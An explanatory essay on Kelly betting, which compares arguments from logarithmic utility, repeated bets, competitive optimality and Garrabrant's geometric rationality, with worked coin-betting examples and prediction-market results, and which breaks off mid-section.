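# Kelly betting, logarithmic utility and Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality

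## What Kelly betting is, and who wrote what about it

Kelly betting is a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a bet. The bettor chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is the average of the logarithm over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The rule is named after John Kelly Jr., a physicist at Bell Labs, who worked it out in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) while asking how fast a gambler with inside information could make money grow. Virtually nobody noticed the paper when it appeared, according to Tijms (2024), but the rule is now widely used.

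Although the arithmetic is not in doubt, why anyone should follow the rule is less settled. In 2021 and 2022, three writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, gave three different answers.

### The $20 stake

Suppose a bettor has $100 and knows that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Someone who thinks the coin is fair offers bets at even odds, so each dollar bet on heads earns a dollar of profit if the coin lands heads and is lost if it lands tails. After betting x dollars on heads, the bettor has either 100 + x or 100 − x dollars.

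Expected wealth is then 0.6(100 + x) + 0.4(100 − x) = 100 + 0.2x, which rises with every extra dollar staked. A bettor who wants the most money on average therefore stakes all $100 and accepts a 40 percent chance of ending with nothing.

A Kelly bettor maximises 0.6 ln(100 + x) + 0.4 ln(100 − x) instead. One more dollar on heads adds roughly 0.6/(100 + x) to this quantity through the heads outcome and takes away roughly 0.4/(100 − x) through the tails outcome. At a stake of zero, the gain is 0.006 and the loss is 0.004, so the first dollar is worth staking. At $20, both are 0.005. Past that point, each further dollar takes away more than it adds, so the Kelly stake is $20.

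The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the probability of winning, b the net odds (the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins) and f the fraction of wealth staked. A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the quantity to maximise is

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

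f = p − (1 − p)/b.

For the coin this is 0.6 − 0.4/1, or 0.2. The fraction doesn't depend on the bettor's starting wealth, so someone with a million dollars would also stake a fifth of it. If heads paid two dollars of profit per dollar staked, the formula would give 0.6 − 0.4/2, or 0.4, a stake of $40. If it paid only fifty cents, f would be −0.2, and the bettor should not bet on heads. The formula recommends staking everything only when a win is certain (p = 1).

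### The geometric expectation

A Kelly bettor can also be described as maximising the geometric expectation, written G, and much of the later argument depends on this description. The ordinary average, or arithmetic expectation, multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For the $20 stake, G is 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about $102.03.

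| Stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

The arithmetic expectation rises with the stake throughout the table. The geometric expectation peaks at $20, and at $40, twice the Kelly stake, it is slightly below what the bettor would have without betting. At $100 it is zero, because tails leaves the bettor with nothing and multiplying by zero gives zero however much heads pays.

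Repeated bets show what G means in practice. If the bettor stakes a fifth of their current wealth on each of ten tosses, and exactly six land heads, the $100 becomes 100 × 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about $122.31. That is growth of 2.03 percent per bet, the same percentage by which the geometric expectation of a single $20 bet exceeds $100.

Maximising G and maximising the expected logarithm always give the same stake. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and exponents become multipliers, so ln(120^0.6 × 80^0.4) equals 0.6 ln 120 + 0.4 ln 80. In general, ln G is the expected logarithm. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the stake with the highest G also has the highest ln G. Geometrically maximising wealth is therefore the same as betting Kelly. The choice between the two forms is partly a matter of taste. Scott Garrabrant, the third of the LessWrong writers, prefers the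 geometric form because its answer is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a "log dollar" would be.

### Utility, and why the logarithm invites a misreading

To anyone who has studied some economics, a logarithm of wealth suggests a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The function describes the agent's preferences, including their willingness to take risks. A bettor whose utility is linear in money values every dollar equally and stakes all $100 on the coin. If utility is logarithmic in money, the bettor values every doubling equally, so going from $50 to $100 is worth as much as going from $100 to $200. Such a bettor would be indifferent between keeping $100 and tossing a fair coin that either halves or doubles it.

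A bettor with logarithmic utility needs no special betting rule, because maximising expected utility already means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives a stake of $20. Someone who stakes $20 on the coin, and follows the formula at all other odds too, behaves exactly as if their utility were logarithmic, but they may have chosen the rule for a reason other than valuing money that way.

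Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century, long before Kelly's paper. He was responding to the St Petersburg paradox, a game whose expected payout is infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. The online note *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility* says Bernoulli had good reasons to maximise expected utility instead of expected wealth, but denies that this removed the paradox. Karl Menger observed in the 1930s that the expected utility becomes infinite again if the prizes are in units of utility instead of dollars. Kelly's coin game is arguably more troubling, since it needs no infinite prizes. *The Kelly Criterion*, another online note, points out that a gambler who keeps betting their whole fortune with a small advantage will almost certainly go broke, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

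### Kelly's own reason

Kelly was writing about communication. Claude Shannon had shown in 1948 that a noisy channel can carry information at a certain rate with as few errors as one likes, provided the sender encodes the messages suitably. Kelly wanted to know what that rate could mean when nobody encodes the messages. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire never errs, the gambler bets everything and doubles his money each time, but if it is right only 60 percent of the time, he is in the same position as the bettor with the coin.

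Betting everything would still maximise the gambler's expected wealth. If he starts with $100, he can expect an average of about $619 after ten such bets. But he has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding $102,400 and a 99.4 percent chance of holding nothing, and Kelly noted that if he carried on indefinitely, he would go broke with probability one. So Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of his capital each time, and looked for the fraction that makes the capital grow fastest in the long run.

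Each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum with one term per bet. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches the expected value of one of them, so the long-run growth rate per bet is the expected logarithm of a single bet's factor. At even odds, the fraction of capital to bet that maximises this rate is twice the probability of winning, minus one, which for the 60 percent coin is again a fifth. Kelly's treatment of less favourable odds is more involved, but for a single bet it reduces to the formula above. The maximum growth rate also equals Shannon's rate. A wire that is right 60 percent of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, and 2^0.029 is about 1.0203, which again gives growth of 2.03 percent per game.

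Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his money because logarithms add up over repeated bets. The reason, Kelly wrote, has "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payout, even if he values money just as the first gambler does, because his winnings don't compound.

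Kelly showed that his gambler would eventually get and stay ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, but he left open how the strategy compares with ones that change over time. He also acknowledged that if the game stops after a set number of bets, whether to bet everything depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. Real bettors do stop at some point, so this question of utility applies to them.

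### The LessWrong posts

SimonM (2021) published *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* in February. Two recent discussions on the forum had focused on the formula for a single bet and said little about why it is useful. SimonM opened by stating three times that Kelly is about repeated bets and not about logarithmic utility. SimonM later added "(just)" to the title, with a note expressing regret about the opening lines, but left them in for posterity.

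The correction matters because the body of the post is milder than its opening. SimonM says that Kelly betting does maximise logarithmic utility, and that mathematically it makes no difference which way one looks at it. SimonM argues only that thinking about repeated bets is more useful, particularly for people who are unsure what their utility function is but know they want to avoid ruin.

Abram Demski, a researcher who had already argued the point at length in the comments, replied on 1 March 2021 with a post called "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility". Demski claimed that nearly every argument for the formula either is flawed or assumes somewhere that utility is logarithmic in money. Demski still thought the formula was a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility seems to be roughly logarithmic.

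Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) came more than a year and a half later and was not a reply to either of them. It collects eight posts, published in November and December, on what the introduction calls "a cluster of techniques and behaviors that tend to maximize the geometric expectation". These include Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and Thompson sampling. Nash bargaining settles on a joint choice by maximising the product of the parties' gains. In Thompson sampling, an agent tries each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. Garrabrant adds that Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is "arguably" another such technique.

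The posts, in order, are:

1. "Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism"
2. "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority"
3. "The Geometric Expectation"
4. "Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation"
5. "The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality"
6. "Respecting your Local Preferences"
7. "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational"
8. "Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality"

In the second post, Garrabrant makes his new case for Kelly betting, which treats the versions of a person who would exist under each outcome as part-owners of that person's money. In the seventh, he goes well beyond betting and drops one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

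Garrabrant had been thinking about the sequence for months and planned to write it in December. Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and that shares many members with LessWrong. Garrabrant explained in a comment that "FTX caused me to sprint for a week until it was all done", because readers seemed especially interested in the theory at that time. Garrabrant's main concern at first had been less with money than with giving effective altruists a reason not to feel guilty whenever they stopped to have fun, and not to let calculations about astronomically large futures crowd out everything else. Kelly betting was meant mostly as an analogy for not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

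SimonM, Demski and Garrabrant all consider the Kelly stake sensible, but for different reasons. The difference is clearest for a bettor who will toss the 60 percent coin once and never bet again. SimonM's reason for staking $20 does not apply, because there is nothing to compound. For Demski, the answer depends on whether the bettor's utility is close to logarithmic in money. Garrabrant's argument still supports staking $20, even if the bettor values every dollar equally.

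## Do repeated bets justify Kelly betting, or does logarithmic utility?

SimonM's case starts from how returns compound. If a stock rises 1 percent one day and falls 1 percent the next, an investor who holds it for both days ends with 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 of their starting money, even though the two returns average zero. This loss is called variance drag. A rise and a fall of the same size r multiply the money by (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r², so doubling the size of the swings quadruples the loss.

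### A good stock that loses money

SimonM's main example comes from *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), by the physicist Ole Peters. Each day a stock gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent, with equal probability. The average return is 5 percent a day (SimonM mistakenly gives 10 percent). But someone who keeps all their money in the stock has only 90 percent of it left after one good day and one bad day, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

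SimonM's remedy is to hold less of the stock. If an investor rebalances every morning to keep a fraction f of their wealth in the stock, a good day and a bad day together multiply wealth by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f². This is largest at f = 0.25, the Kelly holding.

| Share of wealth in the stock | Effect of one good and one bad day | $100 after 50 good and 50 bad days | Expected wealth after 100 days |
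|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.008 | $149 | $165 |
| 25% | × 1.0125 | $186 | $346 |
| 50% | × 1 | $100 | $1,181 |
| 100% | × 0.9 | $0.52 | $13,150 |

The last two columns rank the holdings very differently. An investor who holds only the stock needs at least 56 good days out of 100 to profit, and the chance of that is about 14 percent. More than nine-tenths of the $13,150 comes from outcomes with 65 or more good days, which happen less than 0.2 percent of the time.

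An investor with logarithmic utility would also choose the 25 percent holding, as SimonM concedes in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*. John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, objected in a comment that repetition isn't enough, because returns must also multiply and the bets must be independent. Many high-frequency traders' profits add up instead of compounding, because the opportunities they exploit are limited in size and they couldn't bet twice as much if they had twice the money. Kelly betting therefore isn't optimal for them, however often they trade. SimonM later added a note to the post calling Wentworth's comment a better summary than the post itself.

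### Why repetition doesn't move someone who only wants money

In the reply "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility", Demski divides arguments for Kelly betting into those that are flawed and those that assume logarithmic utility, but allows that there may be "some mind-blowing argument I haven't seen before" that is neither.

Demski thinks the simplest argument from repetition, that maximising expected money is right for a single bet but wrong over many, is mistaken. Suppose two successive bets multiply a bettor's money by random factors S₁ and S₂. If the factors are independent, E[S₁S₂] = E[S₁] × E[S₂], so the bettor maximises expected money over both bets by maximising it on each. The same holds for any number of bets. On the 60 percent coin, staking a fifth of one's money twice gives an expected $108.16, while staking everything twice gives an expected $144, even after accounting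 for the 64 percent chance of ending with nothing.

A bettor who values every dollar equally should stake everything every time, and will almost certainly go broke. Demski agrees this looks crazy, but thinks the problem is the utility function. Someone who dislikes the all-in strategy over a hundred bets has learned that they don't value money linearly, which is just as true when they make only one bet.

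SimonM agreed with most of this, but replied that the post was meant to give some intuition to people who don't know their utility function, not to prove that they should bet Kelly. So the two disagree less than the titles suggest. Both accept that a person can look at what happens over many bets to decide how much risk they want. Demski adds that this person is learning something about their utility.

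### Typical outcomes and average outcomes

Wentworth's own derivation starts from the growth rate of wealth rather than expected money. Over many independent bets, the logarithm of wealth almost certainly grows at close to its expected rate. So a bettor who wants the highest median wealth, or the highest wealth at any other fixed percentile, will end up betting roughly Kelly. Demski replied that this ignores the rare outcomes in which the bettor becomes enormously rich, even though those outcomes account for most of the expected wealth.

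Demski illustrates the problem with a game of 100 flips of a fair coin. The player starts with $100. Heads returns three times the stake and tails loses it, so the net odds are 2 and the Kelly stake is a quarter of the player's money. If the player stakes half instead, each win doubles their money and each loss halves it, so they break even with 50 wins and 50 losses. With 51 wins they finish with $400, and with 49 they finish with $25. Each of these results is almost as likely as an even split, and the two average $212.50, so a player who stakes half finishes well ahead on average.

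With more flips, the proportion of heads settles towards one half, but the number of heads tends to stray further from half the total, and each extra win in place of a loss multiplies the player's money by four. Five extra wins, which is ordinary luck in 100 flips, turn $100 into $102,400. Averaged over all possible results, the half-stake yields about $490 billion and the Kelly stake about $13 million. Yet the half-stake player finishes ahead of the Kelly player only if at least 59 flips land heads, which has a probability of about 4.4 percent.

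Demski objects that nobody would accept maximising the median as a general rule, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 49 percent of outcomes are. Maximising the second percentile instead would take disasters into account, but if there is an unavoidable 10 percent chance of the worst possible result, every option looks equally bad at that percentile and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If a single strategy were best at every percentile, everyone who prefers more money to less would choose it, whatever their utility function. Kelly betting comes close to this only in the limit, because after any finite number of flips the best possible result still comes from staking everything and winning every time.

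The economist Paul Samuelson had made a similar objection fifty years earlier in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971, reprinted 2011). Samuelson granted that someone who maximises the geometric mean is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long enough sequence of bets, but called it a "false corollary" that the strategy is therefore optimal, or even nearly optimal. His counterexample was the family of utility functions x^γ/γ, where x is wealth and γ is any number other than zero.

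A square-root utility function (γ = ½) shows how this works on the 60 percent coin. The bettor maximises 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f), which gives a stake of 5/13, or about 38 percent of their money. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the best stake is the same on every toss, however many there are. To this bettor, 100 tosses at 38 percent are worth as much as a guaranteed $5,050, compared with about $1,980 for 100 tosses at the Kelly stake, and the gap widens with every further toss.

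In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), Samuelson conceded that the Kelly bettor would, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but still preferred to follow his own taste for risk. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly betting for maximising median wealth and reaching large goals quickly, but lists extremely large bets in situations that look very favourable among its bad properties. For example, at even odds and a 99 percent chance of winning, the Kelly bet is 98 percent of one's wealth.

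Samuelson accepted everything the law of large numbers implies and still bet differently from a Kelly bettor, so the law can't settle whether repeated bets justify Kelly betting. Caring about typical outcomes could still be rational.

### Peters and averages over time

Peters, who founded the programme called ergodicity economics, offers a more ambitious version of the argument from repetition. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time for one person equals its average over many people at one moment. Wealth held in the 50/40 stock is not ergodic. Averaged over many investors, it grows by 5 percent a day, but a single investor's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a day in the long run. Peters criticises expected utility theory for "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity" and wants people to maximise the rate at which their own wealth grows over time.

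For compounding bets, that means Kelly betting. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters said that his solution was mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but saw an advantage in not having to choose a utility function. Demski thinks Peters has in effect chosen one anyway, because a growth rate uses the ratio of wealth after a bet to wealth before it, which Demski calls "just a sneaky way to take the logarithm". Demski also questions treating one decision as part of an endless series, since real people die and stop betting. SimonM, who took the example of the stock from Peters, didn't put much weight on Peters's wider theory either.

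Economists have been harsher. Ford and Kay's *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes ergodicity economics as the old idea of maximising growth "with a new metaphysical justification". It argues that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty cannot leave out psychology, which Peters hopes to do. *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), by Peters, Oliver Hulme and others, says that Ford and Kay misread the theory as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains. It also points to laboratory experiments in which the theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

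In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) had people make risky choices under different rules for how their wealth changed, updated each person's wealth after every choice, and estimated a separate utility function for each set of rules. They found strong evidence that people took different risks under different rules, in a way consistent with maximising long-run growth. This counts against the idea that a single fixed utility curve describes how people bet, and it fits SimonM's view that compounding matters to them. But because the experiment measures only what people do, it can't show that someone who values every dollar equally and stakes everything is making a mistake.

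*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a standard learning algorithm, PPO, on an adapted version of the same gamble. The strategies it learned were less damaging than staking everything, but they still lost money over time.

### Do many bets make utility logarithmic?

Demski once believed in a more promising link between repeated bets and logarithmic utility. The prospect of future bets can change what money is worth now. Suppose someone needs $5 for a bus and cares about nothing else. If a stranger at the stop offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, $2.50 goes from being worthless to being worth half as much as $5, because it gives a 50 percent chance of catching the bus. Perhaps a long series of bets would reshape almost any cautious person's utility in this way until it was nearly logarithmic. Kelly betting would then be good advice for nearly everyone who has many bets ahead.

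A result by the economist Jan Mossin, which SimonM had cited, changed Demski's mind. Mossin showed that people with certain utility functions can treat each bet as if it were their last and still do the best they can over the whole series. Linear and logarithmic utility have this property, and so do Samuelson's power functions, which is why the square-root bettor keeps staking 38 percent. For these people, future bets leave the utility function unchanged rather than making it closer to logarithmic.

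Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes the same point for an investor who divides their money between a stock fund and a safe asset. The best share to put in stocks is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where μ is the expected return on stocks, r the safe rate, σ the volatility of stocks and γ now the investor's aversion to risk. This share does not depend on how long the money is invested. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. With μ at 7 percent, r at 2 percent and σ at 20 percent, the logarithmic investor borrows to hold 125 percent of their wealth in stocks, while an investor with γ = 2 holds 62.5 percent. This is half the Kelly amount, a form of what gamblers call fractional Kelly.

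Some of Demski's readers tried to defend the idea. One pointed out that only a tiny fraction of possible utility functions have Mossin's property, and suggested that Kelly betting would do well as long as extremely unlikely outcomes don't dominate the expected utility, as they might if utility has an upper limit that typical winnings don't approach.

Samuelson had already studied limits on utility of this kind, and his results provide only part of what the commenter wanted. An upper limit alone doesn't justify Kelly betting. A bettor with utility −1/x, where x is wealth, has utility that never rises above zero, but stakes about 10 percent of their wealth on every toss of the 60 percent coin, half the Kelly stake. If utility also stays finite when wealth falls to zero, Kelly betting can be the best of the strategies that always stake the same fraction. Even then, many nearby fractions do equally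 well in the limit of many bets, and the best strategy overall varies the stake, usually taking more risk than Kelly when the bettor is poor and less when they are rich.

Another commenter gave a cleaner example. Someone who wants to turn a small sum into a very large one, and cares only about how long it takes, should bet approximately Kelly, because the time needed depends on how fast the logarithm of their wealth grows. Their utility is linear in time, not logarithmic in money, so this is a real exception to Demski's claim, though, as the commenter admitted, not a very realistic one.

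### Getting ahead of another bettor

SimonM says that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time, and calls this competitive optimality. This is the argument Demski was willing to put in the "mind-blowing" group. Demski noted that people enjoy being the richest person they know, so competitive optimality could matter to them whatever the shape of their utility function.

The claim is false when stated that simply. If one bettor stakes $20 on the 60 percent coin and another stakes $21, heads leaves them with $120 and $121, so the second bettor finishes ahead 60 percent of the time. Demski explained the supposed result by saying that Kelly betting maximises the median, but it doesn't do so on a single toss, where the median is $120 for the Kelly bettor and $121 for the other.

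The theorem behind the claim also requires that investors can randomize their capital before investing it. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, 1980) considers two investors who start with equal capital and each want to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange their capital for a random, nonnegative amount whose average is no more than they gave up. The best strategy is to exchange it for an amount spread evenly between zero and twice the starting capital, then invest that amount using the Kelly strategy. An opponent has at most a 50% chance of finishing ahead of an investor who does this.

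Without the exchange, the $21 bettor finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.6. If the Kelly bettor first multiplies their $100 by a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the $21 bettor finishes ahead when U is less than 121/120 after heads, or less than 79/80 after tails. The chance that U falls below any number in its range is half that number, so the $21 bettor wins with probability ½ × (0.6 × 121/120 + 0.4 × 79/80), exactly one half. The proof works for other rivals because the expected ratio of anyone's final wealth to the Kelly bettor's, before any exchange, is never more than one.

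The exchange protects the Kelly bettor against the $21 bettor, but one time in twenty it leaves the Kelly bettor with less than $10 before the coin is tossed. Anyone who chose Kelly betting to avoid ruin would be foolish to accept the exchange.

Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, showed that ordinary Kelly betting, without the exchange, is optimal for someone who wants to maximize the expected ratio of their wealth to their opponent's. SimonM lists a version of this result as a sign that Kelly outperforms every other strategy in the long run. But Finkelstein and Whitley, in *Optimal Strategies for Repeated Games*, found that many other strategies achieve an expected ratio of exactly one against Kelly, which they said weakened the criterion. With the 60 percent coin, every stake on heads gives this ratio. Even a bettor who stakes all $100 has an expected ratio of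 0.6 × 200/120 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.

Kelly's original result still holds: his gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction and stays ahead. Wentworth took this as a reason to expect something like Kelly betting wherever strategies have evolved through competition, and Demski came to agree that traders who evolved under Kelly's conditions would probably look like Kelly bettors. However, *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run "can be quite long" when the investments are risky. Against a rival who stakes 40 percent on every toss of the 60 percent coin, the Kelly bettor is ahead with probability 40 percent after one toss, 62 percent after ten and 87 percent after a hundred. Against a rival who stakes 21 percent, the probability is only about 70 percent after ten thousand tosses.

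## Garrabrant's argument: each possible outcome owns a share of the money

Garrabrant calls the long-run argument for Kelly betting "very good" but gives a different reason in the second post in the sequence. Someone who doesn't yet know how a coin has landed is deciding for two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails.

With the 60 percent coin, heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist as tails-self, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much if heads-self has it. Garrabrant describes staking all $100 on heads as seizing tails-self's money for the greater good. He suggests instead treating each self as owning a share of the money equal to its probability.

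Heads-self then owns $60 and bets it all on heads, because it will exist to spend the money only if the coin lands heads. Tails-self bets its $40 on tails for the same reason. At even odds, the $40 bet on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. If the coin lands heads, heads-self's $60 becomes $120, and if it lands tails, tails-self's $40 becomes $80.

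For other odds, we can convert the odds into a price, which is the cost of a claim that pays $1 if the outcome occurs. At net odds of b the price is 1/(1 + b), so at even odds each side costs 50 cents. If heads pays two dollars of profit per dollar staked, a claim on heads costs 33⅓ cents, and a bookmaker who takes no cut will sell a claim on tails for 66⅔ cents. Heads-self's $60 then buys claims that pay $180 if the coin lands heads, and tails-self's $40 buys claims that pay $60 if it lands tails. The Kelly formula gives the same result, since at these odds it stakes $40 on heads, which leaves the bettor with $180 after heads or $60 after tails.

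The bettor splits the money 60 to 40 in both cases, regardless of the odds. This part of the argument is old. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) points out that Kelly's original paper showed the best strategy when the odds are fair is to bet on each outcome in proportion to the bettor's probability for it.

### Kelly and Marge

Garrabrant next adds a friend called Kelly, who also has $100 but thinks the coin has a 90 percent chance of landing tails. Her possible selves bet $90 on tails and $10 on heads, a net bet of $80 on tails. Garrabrant is betting $20 on heads, so their combined bet is a net $60 on tails.

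Another friend, Marge, has $200 and knows nothing about coins. She thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she averages their probabilities and gives tails a 65 percent chance. She bets $130 on tails and $70 on heads. Her net bet is $60 on tails, the same as the other two's combined bet, so an outsider couldn't tell the two apart.

Bettors who stake everything on the more likely outcome don't have this property. Garrabrant would put $100 on heads and Kelly $100 on tails, which would cancel out, while Marge would put $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this kind of betting to majority voting, where the result depends on the boundaries between voting blocs, and Kelly betting to proportional representation, where it doesn't.

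The match continues after the coin lands. Suppose the first toss is heads and the friends bet again on the same coin. Garrabrant had given heads a probability of 0.6 and Kelly had given it 0.1, so by Bayes' rule Marge should now trust Garrabrant six times as much as Kelly. Her probability of heads becomes 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 53 percent. She bets $74 of her $140 on heads and $66 on tails, a net bet of $8 on heads. The table adds a second toss, which lands tails.

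| | Garrabrant | Kelly | Garrabrant and Kelly together | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| First bet | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Money after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| Second bet | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |
| Money after tails | $96 | $36 | $132 | $132 |

After the first toss, Garrabrant has six times as much money as Kelly, the same ratio as Marge's trust in them. After the second, the ratio is 96 to 36, or 8 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the same ratio, since (6 × 0.4) to (1 × 0.9) is also 8 to 3.

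### Why wealth follows Bayes' rule

Suppose a bettor has wealth w and gives an outcome probability p, and that a claim paying $1 if the outcome occurs costs m dollars. The bettor spends wp on these claims, and each dollar buys 1/m of them. If the outcome occurs, the bettor ends up with wp/m, which multiplies their wealth by p/m. For Garrabrant's first bet this is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

Everyone in the group faces the same price, so it cancels when their wealth is compared. Bettor i's share of the group's money after the outcome is

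wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …).

This is Bayes' rule, with each bettor's starting share as the prior probability that they are right. The group's total is (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)/m. A single bettor who started with all the money and believed the wealth-weighted average of everyone's probabilities would have the same amount, so Marge's money always matches the other two's.

Garrabrant uses this as a model of a single mind. A person unsure which of several hypotheses is true can think of each one as a bettor whose money is the person's confidence in it. The bettors gain or lose money as new evidence comes in.

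Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had proved this mathematics ten years earlier, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), for a market in which traders buy and sell claims on an event among themselves. If all the traders bet Kelly and ignore their own effect on the price, the price at which purchases match sales is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. With only Garrabrant and Kelly trading, a claim on heads would cost 35 cents. If the coin landed heads, Garrabrant would have 100 × 0.6/0.35, or about $171, and Kelly about $29, again a ratio of 6 to 1.

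Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on any trader being right. They score a forecaster by adding up ln(1/p) over all the events, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower total is better. A trader's share of the money after any round is their starting share w times e^(L − Lᵢ), where L is the market's total and Lᵢ is the trader's. No share can exceed one, so L is at most Lᵢ + ln(1/w). If Garrabrant and Kelly start with half the money each, the market's total can exceed the better trader's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, even if an adversary chooses how every toss lands. But if both traders are badly wrong about the coin, the market will be too.

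Beuoy extends the result to bettors who change their minds while they still have money at stake, and uses it to grade forecasters. In one example, Bob and Alice have $50 each and forecast a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80 percent chance and Alice gives it 50 percent, so they bet against each other at odds that imply a 65 percent chance. If Bob drops to 50 percent after the first quarter, his position is worth about $45, and he has lost credibility before anyone knows who will win. Simulations tested the method on 110 pairs of models, with one correct and one incorrect model in each pair. After 50 games, comparing the bettors' money identified the correct model at least as reliably as two standard scoring methods in all but two pairs. After a single game, it was only slightly better.

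### Half Kelly as deference to the market

Many gamblers think the full Kelly stake is too risky and bet a fixed fraction of it. This practice, fractional Kelly, can look like an arbitrary safety margin. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave it a more precise meaning. If λ is the fraction of the Kelly stake and m is the market's price for the outcome, then fractional Kelly is the same as full Kelly with the probability

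λp + (1 − λ)m.

The bettor averages their own opinion with the market's. With the 60 percent coin at even odds, a half-Kelly bettor stakes $10, the same as a full-Kelly bettor who thinks heads has a 55 percent chance. In one version of the model, λ is the number of observations behind the bettor's opinion divided by the total behind both opinions.

SimonM recommends the same reading in another LessWrong post, *Never Go Full Kelly*. The post says half Kelly suits someone who knows as much as the market but knows different things. Demski pointed out in the comments that this is full Kelly for a bettor who has updated on the market's opinion.

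Garrabrant's version splits the bettor into two bettors, each with half the money. One uses the original bettor's probabilities and bets Kelly, staking 20 percent of $50, or $10. The other uses the market's probabilities and bets nothing, because no bet is worth making at those probabilities.

The two halves should become unequal as evidence comes in, but a half-Kelly bettor keeps them equal. If the coin lands heads, the first half has $60 and the second still has $50. A strict Bayesian would leave the winnings in the first half and next stake 20 percent of $60, or $12. The half-Kelly bettor stakes 10 percent of the whole $110, or $11, which amounts to moving $5 from the winning half to the half kept out of the betting. Garrabrant calls this a subsidy for deferring to the market, and finds it reasonable for people who don't fully trust themselves to update correctly.

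Beygelzimer and colleagues would rather the bettor raise λ after being right and lower it after being wrong. A bettor who starts with λ at one half and follows this rule can never lose more than half their money. When they simulated a market of 100 traders who all kept λ at 0.2, the price depended more heavily on recent events and, unlike the observed frequency, never settled.

Forgetting the past can be useful if the world changes or if none of the bettor's hypotheses is right. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) showed that a strict Bayesian whose hypotheses exclude the truth, even by a tiny margin, will eventually lose almost their entire share of the market to a cautious learner that assumes much less. They propose a modified update that stops any hypothesis from losing all its weight, so that it can recover if conditions change. Garrabrant's subsidy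 is a different procedure, but it also prevents a losing view from being eliminated, so their work gives some support to the idea that a sensible bettor might deliberately depart from Bayes' rule.

### When winning pays only 95 cents

So far the price of heads and the price of tails have added up to one dollar. A LessWrong post from 2025, written to make Garrabrant's sequence easier to follow, uses this condition to derive the full Kelly formula.

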